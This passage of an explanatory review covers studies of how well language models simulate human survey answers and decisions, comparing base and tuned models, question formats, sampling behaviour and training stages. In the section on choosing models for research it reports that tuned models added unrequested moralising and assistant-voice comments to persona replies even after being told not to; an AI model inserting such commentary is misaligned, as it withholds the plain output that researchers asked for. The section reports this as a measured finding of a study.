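| Matrix games | Which of two moves to make, for example cooperate or defect | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
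| Total | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

For each decision, the prompt gave the rules, the person's role and the history of the game, and ended just before the answer. The researchers read the probability that the model assigned to each permitted answer and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. If a model assigned 0.54 to "accept" and 0.36 to "reject", with the rest on other words, the predicted probability of acceptance was 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The researchers then correlated these predictions with the real decisions, coded as 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor.

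Base models predicted actual conduct better than tuned models in 213 of 235 comparisons. Qwen models accounted for 97 of the comparisons, but base models also did better in 131 of the other 138. In bargaining, base models' typical lead in correlation grew from 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion.

The ratio depends partly on which comparisons count. The 120 pairs and four families of games gave 480 possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model gave the permitted answers less than 80 per cent of its probability on average, because the rescaled figures would then be unreliable. They also dropped pairs in which both correlations were below 0.3. With neither filter, base models win 380 to 100, or 3.8 to 1. With only the first, they win 284 to 50. The second has the largest effect in persuasion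 games, where it removes 13 of the tuned models' 17 wins and only 3 of the base models' 35. The filters make the lead look much larger, but base models are clearly ahead without them.

A model that wins a comparison may still predict people poorly. In bargaining, the highest correlation between any model's predictions and people's decisions was 0.45. Correlations with single yes-or-no decisions are usually modest, since even someone who knew the true probabilities could not foresee every choice. But some tuned models did worse than chance. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 in bargaining and the tuned version had −0.27, so the tuned model tended to predict acceptance where people refused.

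The format of the prompt does not explain the difference. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and tuned models received the chat format they had learned. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format. They also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation across the ten alternative wordings that gave usable results. One version told the model to predict what a participant had decided, and base models won 105 to 3, so the tuned models were not just choosing the move they would make themselves. Telling the models to maximise personal gain also made little difference, and base models won 100 to 6.

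### One offer with two histories

An invented example shows how the history of a game can make the two kinds of prediction differ. Alice and Bob have 12 rounds to divide $100, and the money loses a tenth of its value each round. They take turns proposing a division, starting with Alice, so Bob makes the last offer. He offers Alice $30, which is worth 30 × 0.9¹¹ = $9.41 in first-round money. If she refuses, she gets nothing, so if she wants only money, she should accept, however Bob has behaved.

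In the first history, Bob opened with a low offer and raised it each time. In the second, Bob offered $45 in round 10 and cut it to $30 after Alice refused. Suppose 80 per cent of people would accept after the first history but only 40 per cent after the second, because the others would give up $9 to punish Bob. A base model trained on many accounts of quarrels might predict roughly these shares.

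If 60 per cent of raters prefer accepting and β is 0.1, the formula for preference training multiplies the odds of accepting by about 58, as in the earlier 60/40 example. The predicted acceptance rises to 99.6 per cent after the first history and 97.5 per cent after the second, so the difference between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 2.

Shapira and colleagues use the same formula to explain their results, arguing that training suppresses the less approved behaviour that repeated games bring out. But pushing every prediction equally towards acceptance would not explain why the correlation changed from 0.39 to −0.27. The first history would still have the higher prediction, and a correlation depends largely on which decisions get the higher predictions, so tuning must have changed their order.

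That could happen if approval also depended on the history. If 70 per cent of raters preferred accepting after the second history, perhaps because they like to see a quarrel end, predicted acceptance after that history would rise to 99.97 per cent, higher than after the first. Shapira and colleagues did not measure which moves raters approve of, so this is a guess. Collecting ratings of different moves at the same points in the games would test it.

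The results by round support the idea that history matters. In the first round, before either player could react to the other, tuned models beat base models 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, although only the bargaining result is statistically clear. From the second round onwards, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8, in the same order. This evidence is strong because both comparisons used the same rules and data source.

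However, all the human participants played against language models or strategies derived from one. In the first three families of games, the interface gave the opponent an ordinary name and did not reveal that it was artificial. In the matrix games, the researchers told participants that their opponent might be a person or an artificial agent. People might retaliate differently against human opponents, who might also provoke them differently.

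### Where tuned models predict better

If tuned models predict decisions well before players have a history with each other, they should also do so in games that people play only once. Shapira and colleagues tested this on about 93,000 human decisions in 2,416 such games, in which two players each choose between two options. Tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons and led in all 12 types of game.

They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between lotteries. In a typical problem, one lottery pays $10 with a 60 per cent chance and $2 otherwise, and the other pays $7 with an 80 per cent chance and $1 otherwise. The first pays $6.80 on average and the second $5.80, so a person who wants the most money on average should take the first.

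Shapira and colleagues argue that people follow normative theory more closely in simple problems such as one-shot games. In these games, the shares of people who chose each option correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Tuned models' predictions also correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than base models' did (0.41 compared with 0.28). Another possible reason is that tuning reinforces the answers given in textbooks, which discuss many of these games.

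The 4.1 to 1 result does not fit the detailed figures in the same paper. For the one-shot games, every model's listed correlation with human choices is between −0.13 and 0.16, so the filter at 0.3 should have removed every pair. The listed figures may come from a different calculation, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the first-round results are better evidence.

The lottery figures have no such problem, but the advantage of tuning varies by model family. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, tuning raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.46 to 0.69. Among the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, the base model was better in 12, the tuned model was better in two, and the two models were equal to two decimal places in the other two. Tuning may therefore improve lottery predictions partly by helping models interpret the question, which the larger Qwen base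 models could perhaps already do.

### Questions on which people agree or disagree

SIMBENCH, the benchmark of 20 datasets, covers surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, but no repeated interaction. Hu and colleagues used it to compare 13 base models with their tuned versions, sorting the questions by how much people disagreed. On questions with the most agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 per cent on a question with two options. On more evenly divided questions, the base models scored higher.

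The correlation between disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.94. This figure is based on averages for groups of questions, so the pattern for individual questions must be less regular.

A model that puts most of its probability on one answer does well when most people give that answer and badly when they are divided. Hu and colleagues estimated that reduced variety in the answers lowered tuned models' scores by 1.74 points on average, while the other effects of tuning, probably including better instruction following, raised them by 6.46. Tuned models therefore usually scored higher overall, at least above about 10 billion parameters. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 27.61 and the base version 13.34. Base models' success in repeated games does not make them better simulators of people in general.

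The two studies also obtained predictions from tuned models in different ways. Hu and colleagues prompted them for percentages, which works better for tuned models, while Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities for both base and tuned models. The tuned models in the Shapira study might have predicted the games better if prompted for percentages. Repeating the test that way would show how much of the base models' lead is due to the method.

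The top five models on SIMBENCH, all tuned, predicted people's stated attitudes better than the choices people make between gambles or in moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulative behaviour and belief in conspiracy theories, they often did worse than if they had given every answer the same probability. Developers may discourage models from endorsing such behaviour and beliefs, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also did badly at predicting how funny people find jokes.

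### Predicting that people will be rational

Models can also mispredict people's choices by expecting them to calculate. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions from five models with people's answers to 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

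The contrast between 0.94 and 0.48 exaggerates the difference somewhat. The model's predictions were all-or-nothing, like the rule, while the human figures were the shares of people who chose each gamble. Shares cannot match an all-or-nothing rule perfectly unless everyone chooses the same way.

Reasoning helped GPT-4 Turbo identify the more popular gamble, but made its predictions too certain. The correlation between its predictions and people's choices rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but the average squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160. Asking GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's made its predictions less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

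A second experiment suggests why raters might not notice the problem. Participants in an earlier study had seen 47 choices between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet. Someone who takes a single sweet over two others, for example, probably likes it a lot. People draw such conclusions as if the chooser were rational, and when GPT-4o ranked the same choices, its ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97. Liu and colleagues suggest that models match people's expectations of others more closely than they match what people actually do. If raters share these expectations, they may reward a simulated person for being more rational than real people.

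That explanation remains a hypothesis because the study did not compare base and tuned models. Liu and colleagues point out that the expectation could also come from pretraining, since writers and editors remove many mistakes from books and articles.

Newer models may answer less like people simply because they are better at solving problems. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked people and models to judge the likely outcome of 121 board games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses, without playing them. For the 78 games with a known result under optimal play, that result explained 62 per cent of the variation in people's judgments, 71 per cent in those of OpenAI's o3 and 82 per cent in GPT-5's. The fit with people's judgments improved from GPT-4 to o3 and then got worse with GPT-5. Instructions could make o3 judge more like an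 optimal player, but were less effective at making GPT-5 judge like a novice. Training that rewards correct solutions could produce this gap between models and people even if raters had no preference for rational conduct.

The effect of greater capability depends on the task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often gave rational answers. A model could therefore copy people's dislike of risk and still overestimate how well they judge probabilities.

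### Choosing between base and tuned models for research

Researchers who simulate people often need opinions that an assistant is trained to avoid. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models in base and tuned form. Each prompt described a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as a Democrat who dislikes Republicans, and the model then completed that person's opinion. With identical prompts, about 40 per cent of the tuned models' replies contained moralising comments, compared with about 1 per cent of the base models'.

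The team then told the tuned models not to editorialise or reply as an AI assistant, but almost a quarter of their replies still contained comments made as an assistant. A third of the prompts described a dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, compared with 9 per cent of the tuned models'. The gaps between the two kinds of model were much smaller when the question was about cargo shorts, so tuning does not suppress all opinions equally.

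In a second study, Lyman and colleagues compared simulated answers with those of 1,322 Americans who had each described Democrats in four words and Republicans in four words. Base models were more negative than people, while tuned models were more positive. People and base models both used more negative and extreme words about Republicans than about Democrats. This difference was much smaller in the tuned models, which may be desirable in an assistant but makes the simulation less accurate.

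Tuned models did better in other respects. They mentioned social groups about as often as people did, whereas base models mentioned them too often. Most tuned models also stopped after giving four words, while base models usually kept writing, and one went on to write the next question. One small model failed at the task in both its base and tuned forms.

Lyman and colleagues recommend choosing a model that fits the purpose of the research and testing it first on a small version of the task. A base model may suit a study of hostility between groups, while a tuned model may be better when answers must follow a fixed format or contain accurate information. If a study depends on how common each view is, researchers also need human answers for comparison.

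This choice exists only for models with a public base version. All 120 pairs in the study of repeated games were open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot run the same comparison on closed models such as GPT-5. They can still measure how far a closed model's predictions are from people's decisions, but not how much of the error comes from tuning. Some researchers instead train open models further on records of human choices.

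## How much of the mismatch comes from the way models are questioned

How researchers put a survey question to a model and read its reply can affect the result. Reversing the options, leaving out a neutral answer or asking for percentages can change the same model's results. These choices account for a good part of the missing variety and for many errors on individual questions. They explain much less of the lean toward Western opinions, which appears under several methods.

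### The order and labels of the options

Researchers often show a model a multiple-choice question and read the probability it gives to each option's letter as the next token. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested this method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census survey of facts such as sex, income and health insurance.

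One question asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. In the paper's illustration, a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11 when A means yes, and gives A 0.80 and B 0.15 when A means no. Rescaling each pair to add up to 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 with the first order and 0.16 with the second. The average is 0.52, although most people in the census answer no.

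The researchers define A-bias as P(A) − 1/k, where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all orders of the options and k is the number of options. In the example, it is 0.86 − 0.5 = 0.36. Every model had substantial A-bias, and tuned models had about as much as base models. The bias persisted when the option labelled A was not first in the list, so the letter itself mattered, not only its position.

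Once the researchers averaged over all answer orders, the base models' answers were almost evenly spread on every question, regardless of model size. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but on 19 of the 25 questions they were still closer to an even spread.

A model that answers almost at random will seem most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Moderates were the most evenly divided ideological group, and the base models had matched them best. People over 65 were the least evenly divided age group and widowed people the least evenly divided marital group, and the models had seemed to represent both poorly. The resemblance to moderates is therefore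 weak evidence about the base models' training text.

The explanation works less well for text-davinci-003, whose answers were closest to those of liberals and sometimes nearly unanimous, as in its approval of Joe Biden. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and label effects could also have produced this liberal shift, but their evidence is indirect.

Option order has less effect on the strongest recent models, at least when a question has a correct answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options in a law school admission test changed the outcome on 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of questions for frontier models and on 25 to 30 per cent for small ones. Questions of judgment have no correct answer to keep a model's choice steady. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave Claude scenarios about military escalation with five options in random order. Claude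 chose the first option in 22.1 per cent of 29,580 answers, against 20 per cent expected by chance. This average bias is small, but it would hide any larger effects that went in opposite directions on different questions.

Asking a model to reason before answering somewhat reduces its bias toward options in particular positions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" reduced this bias for almost all models on a general knowledge test. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that such prompts do not eliminate it. Researchers who see only a model's written answers therefore still need to vary the order of the options.

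### Forced choices and unstable cultural scores

Scores for how closely a model matches a culture also depend on the format of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the direction of the answer scale and whether the model replied with a number or with the text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of a reversed scale for a cultural difference.

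Leaving out a neutral option can make a model express an opinion it would not otherwise give. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint and also found that GPT-4o preferred some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

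The preferences could still be meaningful despite that result. Developers may have trained GPT-4o to avoid ranking human lives, in which case it would choose the neutral option whether or not it had a weaker underlying preference. The two formats measure different behavior, because only the five-point scale lets the model decline to choose. A comparison with survey respondents should give the model the same options they had.

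Some measures are more sensitive than others to how models are questioned. Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of job application letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on preferences between long-term and short-term thinking, but only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy.

When told to answer as people from particular countries, models were on average 6.14 times as far from human populations as those populations were from each other. After a program optimised the prompts on half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94, so much of the apparent failure came from the original prompt. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing single answers with national averages. If two countries average 2.4 and 2.6 on a four-point scale, they are 0.2 apart, but a model that must answer with a whole number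 is at least 0.4 from either.

The language of the questions also affects the answers, though researchers may treat it as a detail. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave 260 items from the World Values Survey to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Answers from different models in the same language were more alike than answers from the same model in different languages. The tests by Wedgwood and colleagues showed that changing the language does not necessarily bring the answers closer to those of its speakers.

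### Asking the same question again

Survey researchers write a person's recorded answer as X = T + E, where T is the person's stable position and E is error. Suchecki and Florès note that evaluations of silicon samples make the same assumption about simulated respondents, so a simulated person's answers should also vary somewhat from one occasion to the next.

Early tests found too little variation within a session and too much change over time. In 2023, researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answer as 7,530 real respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate feelings towards social groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were reasonably close to the human ones, but individual ratings varied much less. When researchers estimated how the ratings depended on traits such as age and income, 48 per cent of the estimates differed significantly from those for real people, and about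 a third of these had the opposite sign. Ratings of political groups also matched the real ones much less closely when the prompt left out party and ideology.

The same prompt gave noticeably less extreme ratings in July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model, than in April. Two studies that name the same product may therefore have tested different models.

Many current models give nearly the same answers when asked the same questions again. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) submitted each respondent's profile ten times and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the answers are identical. On two survey questions, alpha was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. The temperature was set low, at 0.2, which makes repetition more likely.

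*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) questioned the same 30 simulated respondents 20 times with each of 31 models. For 23 models, the answers were at least as consistent as those of real people who take a survey twice. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 for consistency, compared with a human reference of 0.78. High consistency makes a result easier to reproduce, but *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that a simulated person who answers more consistently than real people is also inaccurate. That standard is better for studies of variety, because simulated people who never change their answers lack some of the variation found in real people.

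### Stating percentages and reproducing them

A model may have learned how opinion divides and still give the same answer every time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first tested this with artificial tasks in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent, giving one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it for the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70 and 30 per cent.

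The model could easily state the percentages because the prompt contained them. Reproducing them across separate calls is harder because the model has no record of its earlier answers and can't balance them. The right mix can only come from the probabilities it gives to A and B in each call.

Those probabilities depend on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If z(A) and z(B) are the logits and T is the temperature, then

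p(A) / p(B) = exp((z(A) − z(B)) / T)

At a temperature of 1, a 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 between the logits of the two answers. GPT-4o's gap was 14.75, which would produce a B about once in 2.5 million calls. At 2, the highest temperature that OpenAI allows, B would still appear less than once in 1,000 calls. Raising B's share to 30 per cent would require a temperature of 14.75 / 0.85, or about 17, at which the model would also produce many irrelevant tokens.

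No single temperature would work for every question, because raising the temperature makes all answers more even, and questions differ in how much evening out they need. For a task with target shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the gap between the top two options was 3.75, which would require a temperature of about 7.

The instruction to answer A 70 per cent of the time widened the gap between A and B, which was 6.50 without it. GPT-4o apparently treated the larger percentage as a sign that A was the correct answer.

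Asking for a list of 20 answers in one call brought the model's answers to within a total variation distance of at most 0.05 from the target on these tasks. But the lists had nearly the same order each time, so they were not 20 random draws. The model can use the answers already in the list to choose the rest so that the whole list fits the target. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one, the model again failed to match the target.

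Newer models vary in how badly they fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and the most common, 73, made up only 11 per cent of its answers. On the 70/30 task, Claude always chose the same option, while GPT-5.4 chose its more common one 77 per cent of the time, so "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for GPT-5.4 on that task. On another task, however, GPT-5.4 chose one option 94.5 per cent of the time when no option should have had more than 50 per cent.

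The survey results are more important because the survey prompts did not contain the right percentages. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from OpinionQA, a set of Pew questions assembled by Santurkar and colleagues. GPT-4o answered 20 of them as each of five described Americans, with 50 calls for each combination of person and question. In 57 of the 100 combinations, it gave the same answer every time.

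For the full set, the researchers compared three ways of estimating American opinion. The first was to collect one answer from each of 100 personas. The second was to do the same while varying the order of the options, the wording and the position of the persona in the prompt. The third was to ask the model directly for percentages. The table gives the total variation distance between each estimate and the Pew results.

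| Tuned model | One answer per persona | With varied prompts | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Asking for percentages removed between a third and just over half of the error without any change to the model. This is the most direct estimate of how much the questioning contributes to the mismatch, at least for American opinion. Chance explains only a little of the difference, because 100 perfect simulated respondents would miss an evenly divided five-option question by about 0.08. A poor choice of personas doesn't explain it, because GPT-4o's error was 0.48 even when the team drew personas from the people who had answered each question.

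Stated percentages may have an advantage on these questions that they would lose on others. Pew publishes its results, and the training text probably includes reports of them, so a model could repeat a published figure without being able to predict opinion on a new subject. This matters in practice because *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) proposes a polling method that relies on the same kind of prompt.

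Small models may also fail to give usable percentages. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave invalid output 85 per cent of the time when asked what percentage of people would choose each answer to World Values Survey questions, many of which have long numeric scales. Percentages for a whole group also don't show which opinions the same person would hold.

Jang and colleagues also tested the effect of the chat format, which makes many comparisons of base and tuned models uncertain. On five artificial tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.20 for the base version of Qwen2.5, 0.54 for the tuned version in its chat format, and 0.46 for the tuned version given the same plain prompt as the base model. The format therefore accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and for almost none of the difference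 for OLMo 2 after instruction tuning.

### Letter probabilities and written answers

Researchers who want one answer per simulated person still have to choose how to get it from the model. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten open models, using 32 million simulated answers. The task was to predict votes in the 2016 US election and two German elections, and answers to seven Pew questions about social change.

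Some methods read the probability of the first token. Others had the model write one of the permitted options, write out its reasoning before answering, or give a percentage for each option. The remaining methods let the model reply freely and then had it classify its own reply.

Taking a model's answer from its first-token probabilities often did worst. Tuned models may begin a reply with words such as "My answer is", so the option letter with the highest probability at the first token can differ from the answer the model would go on to write. The method was also unreliable when the researchers reversed the order of the options or replaced their text with letters. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between these versions was 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 when the model had to write one of the permitted options.

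When models wrote out their answers as percentages, these matched the answers of groups such as women or people in one state well in all four surveys. The improvement over first-token probabilities varied widely between surveys. Written percentages reduced the total variation distance by 0.22 for the 2017 German election and 0.30 for the 2025 German election, but by only 0.03 for the US election, which was not statistically significant. Having models reason before answering did not consistently help.

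These results most weaken the earlier evidence based on token probabilities, including the studies by Santurkar and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. The nearly even answers to the census questions may mean that the letters were a poor way to read the models, rather than that the models had learned nothing about the population. The results also add to the doubt about the base models' lead in repeated games, which Shapira and colleagues measured with token probabilities.

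### Errors that change direction from topic to topic

If questioning has such large effects, a model's errors may not follow any social pattern. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) gave models survey questionnaires and argue for this view in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* On each topic, the models' answers were far from the human ones and varied little, but the direction of the error changed randomly from one topic to the next. They call this machine bias and conclude that models cannot yet replace people in opinion research.

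In their preprint, Boelaert and colleagues contrast machine bias with two other views: that models represent the population well, and that they consistently favour certain social groups. If a model had absorbed the outlook of, say, young urban graduates, its answers should resemble theirs on every subject. They found instead that the answers matched a small part of society on each question, and a different part each time. They therefore agree with critics who warn against simulated respondents, but reject social bias as the reason.

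The loss of variety could produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose 55 per cent of people support one policy and 45 per cent support another. A model that always gives the majority's answer will overstate support for the first policy by 45 percentage points and understate support for the second by the same amount, even though it favours no group. A preference for a particular letter or position would also shift the model's answers in different directions, depending on how each question lists its options.

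Text-davinci-003's conservative answers on religion fit this view, as do GPT-5.4's opposite errors about trust in institutions in India and China. Motoki and colleagues (2025) found that the degree and direction of ChatGPT's political lean depended on the theme. Khan and colleagues also found that, for both models and people, how countries group on one or two cultural dimensions hardly predicted how they group on all six. A model's agreement with a country on one subject is therefore weak evidence of agreement on others.

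Random errors cannot explain the consistent patterns across so many models and questions, however. In the study by Atari and colleagues, GPT's answers matched a nation's less well the further that nation was culturally from the United States. Models from several developers fell in the same half of the cultural map, and every model that simulated US voters had larger typical errors for Republicans than for Democrats. Atari and colleagues also averaged sampled answers, so the problems with first-token probabilities do not account for their result.

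The two views are compatible if each error has a shared part and a part specific to the question:

errorᵢ = b + eᵢ

Here b is the steady lean and eᵢ is the rest of the error on question i. Suppose b is 0.3 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale, and eᵢ follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The model will err in the liberal direction on 62 per cent of questions and in the conservative direction on 38 per cent. With only ten questions, that split could easily look random. Over 100 independent questions, the average error is still expected to be 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.1, so the lean becomes clear.

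Machine bias therefore better describes the error on a single question, which a researcher cannot predict from a model's general lean or remove by subtracting a fixed amount. The general lean matters more for averages over many questions, and for millions of users who ask about many subjects. To find out how much of the question-specific error comes from the format, researchers could repeat the same questions with reversed options and several wordings, and count how often the error changes direction.

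## Which stage of training causes which mismatch

Researchers who follow models through training disagree about whether the mismatch with people begins in pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training. They have also measured different things, including preferences for stereotypes, opinions on policy, variety in answers and agreement with the user. Two studies set out to separate the stages, one by testing models at hundreds of points during training and the other by swapping instruction data between base models.

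### Stereotypes form early in pretraining

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 saved copies of models, some from the first steps of pretraining and some from the end of alignment tuning. Their main test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences that differ by a few words. In one pair, one sentence says that old people can't learn new tricks and the other says the same of young people. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. The table tracks the scores, in per cent, of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI.

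| Point in training | All pairs | Race | Religion | Physical appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 52.6 | 20.7 | 43.1 |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9 | 55.5 | 34.2 | 59.7 |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| End of pretraining | 59.7 | 59.4 | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| After midtraining | 58.8 | 57.9 | 46.8 | 61.1 |
| After instruction tuning | 59.1 | 56.7 | 41.4 | 66.7 |
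| After preference training | 59.9 | 56.3 | 43.2 | 70.8 |
| Final | 59.7 | 56.3 | 44.1 | 70.8 |

An untrained model has learned nothing, so its score of 46.1 reflects chance effects of wording. The overall score made 88 per cent of its total rise in the first 6.8 per cent of pretraining. Alignment tuning then changed it by about one point, well within the margin of error of roughly 2.4 points.

The overall score doesn't show that, between midtraining and the final model, the score for race fell slightly and the score for physical appearance rose by almost 10 points. But only 72 pairs are about appearance, so the rise comes from seven pairs. When the team compared ten copies of another small model that differed only in their random seed, the scores for appearance ranged over 19 points.

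Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes as they learn which words occur together. They counted how often the words in each pair appeared near each other in samples of the pretraining text. From training step 2,000, models preferred the stereotype more often when its words were more strongly linked in the text, even after controls for word frequency and sentence length.

The team also studied the internal activity of three small models and their tuned versions. They weakened a model's stereotyped preference by disrupting its activity at the word naming the group. Copying in activity from the other version then restored the preference about as well as restoring the model's own activity did. Tuning therefore seems to leave the learned association in place, although its strength can change. For stereotypes about professions, the association's strength rose by 14 per cent in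 OLMo 2 and fell by 9 per cent in Llama 3.2.

These tests use the probability a model assigns to bare sentences, so they measure what the model has learned, not what an assistant tells its users. A tuned model could refuse to repeat a stereotype in conversation and still have the same score. The team also tried a multiple-choice test, but the smaller models favoured particular answer letters so strongly that the results were unreliable.

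### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether a tuned model's behaviour comes from its base model or its instruction data. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's older T5-11B, separately on two datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds.

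They then tested the 12 models for 32 cognitive biases. In the test for anchoring, for example, a model decides what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. One version of the prompt first asks whether the share should be more than 74 per cent. The score compares the answers to the two versions and runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shows the usual human bias.

Two of the biases gave opposite results. The scores are averages over the three seeds.

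| Bias | Instruction data | OLMo-7B | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| | Flan | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | Tulu-2 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| | Flan | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) varied with the base model, while loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) varied with the instruction data.

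Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores on all 32 biases as a point and measured the distances between points. Models built on different base models were on average 12 per cent farther apart than models built on the same one. Models tuned on different instruction data were 4 per cent farther apart than models tuned on the same data. The base model also predicted biases better than the instruction data did for six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other groups had tuned. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining.

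By a rough estimate from the published averages, the base model accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation among the four combinations, the instruction data for 30 per cent, and the particular pairing of the two for 25 per cent. Differences between seeds inflate all three figures. After allowing for this, the base model has about twice the effect of the instruction data, which still matters a good deal.

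Some scores varied widely with the random seed. In three runs of T5 on Flan, the score for favouring one's own group was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. A study with only one run of each combination could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about that bias.

Some biases became visible only after tuning. OLMo's base model scored 0.04 for belief bias, while the developers' tuned version scored −0.32. Pretraining can therefore set the direction of a bias that a test of the base model would miss.

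The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of pretraining. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, so the effect of the base model combines all three. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and this may preserve more of the base model's behavior. The Llama 2 and Mistral models had all their weights trained, which makes the second problem less serious. None of these comparisons isolated preference training.

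### How tuning can reduce one error and increase another

Whether tuning improves or worsens a model's answers also depends on the kind of error. Let t be the true value, X the model's answer and m the average of its answers. Then

(X − t)² = (X − m)² + 2(X − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

The middle term averages zero, because X is above m as much as it is below. The average squared error is therefore

(m − t)² + Var(X)

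which is the squared bias plus the variance. Bias here is the steady part of the error, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average.

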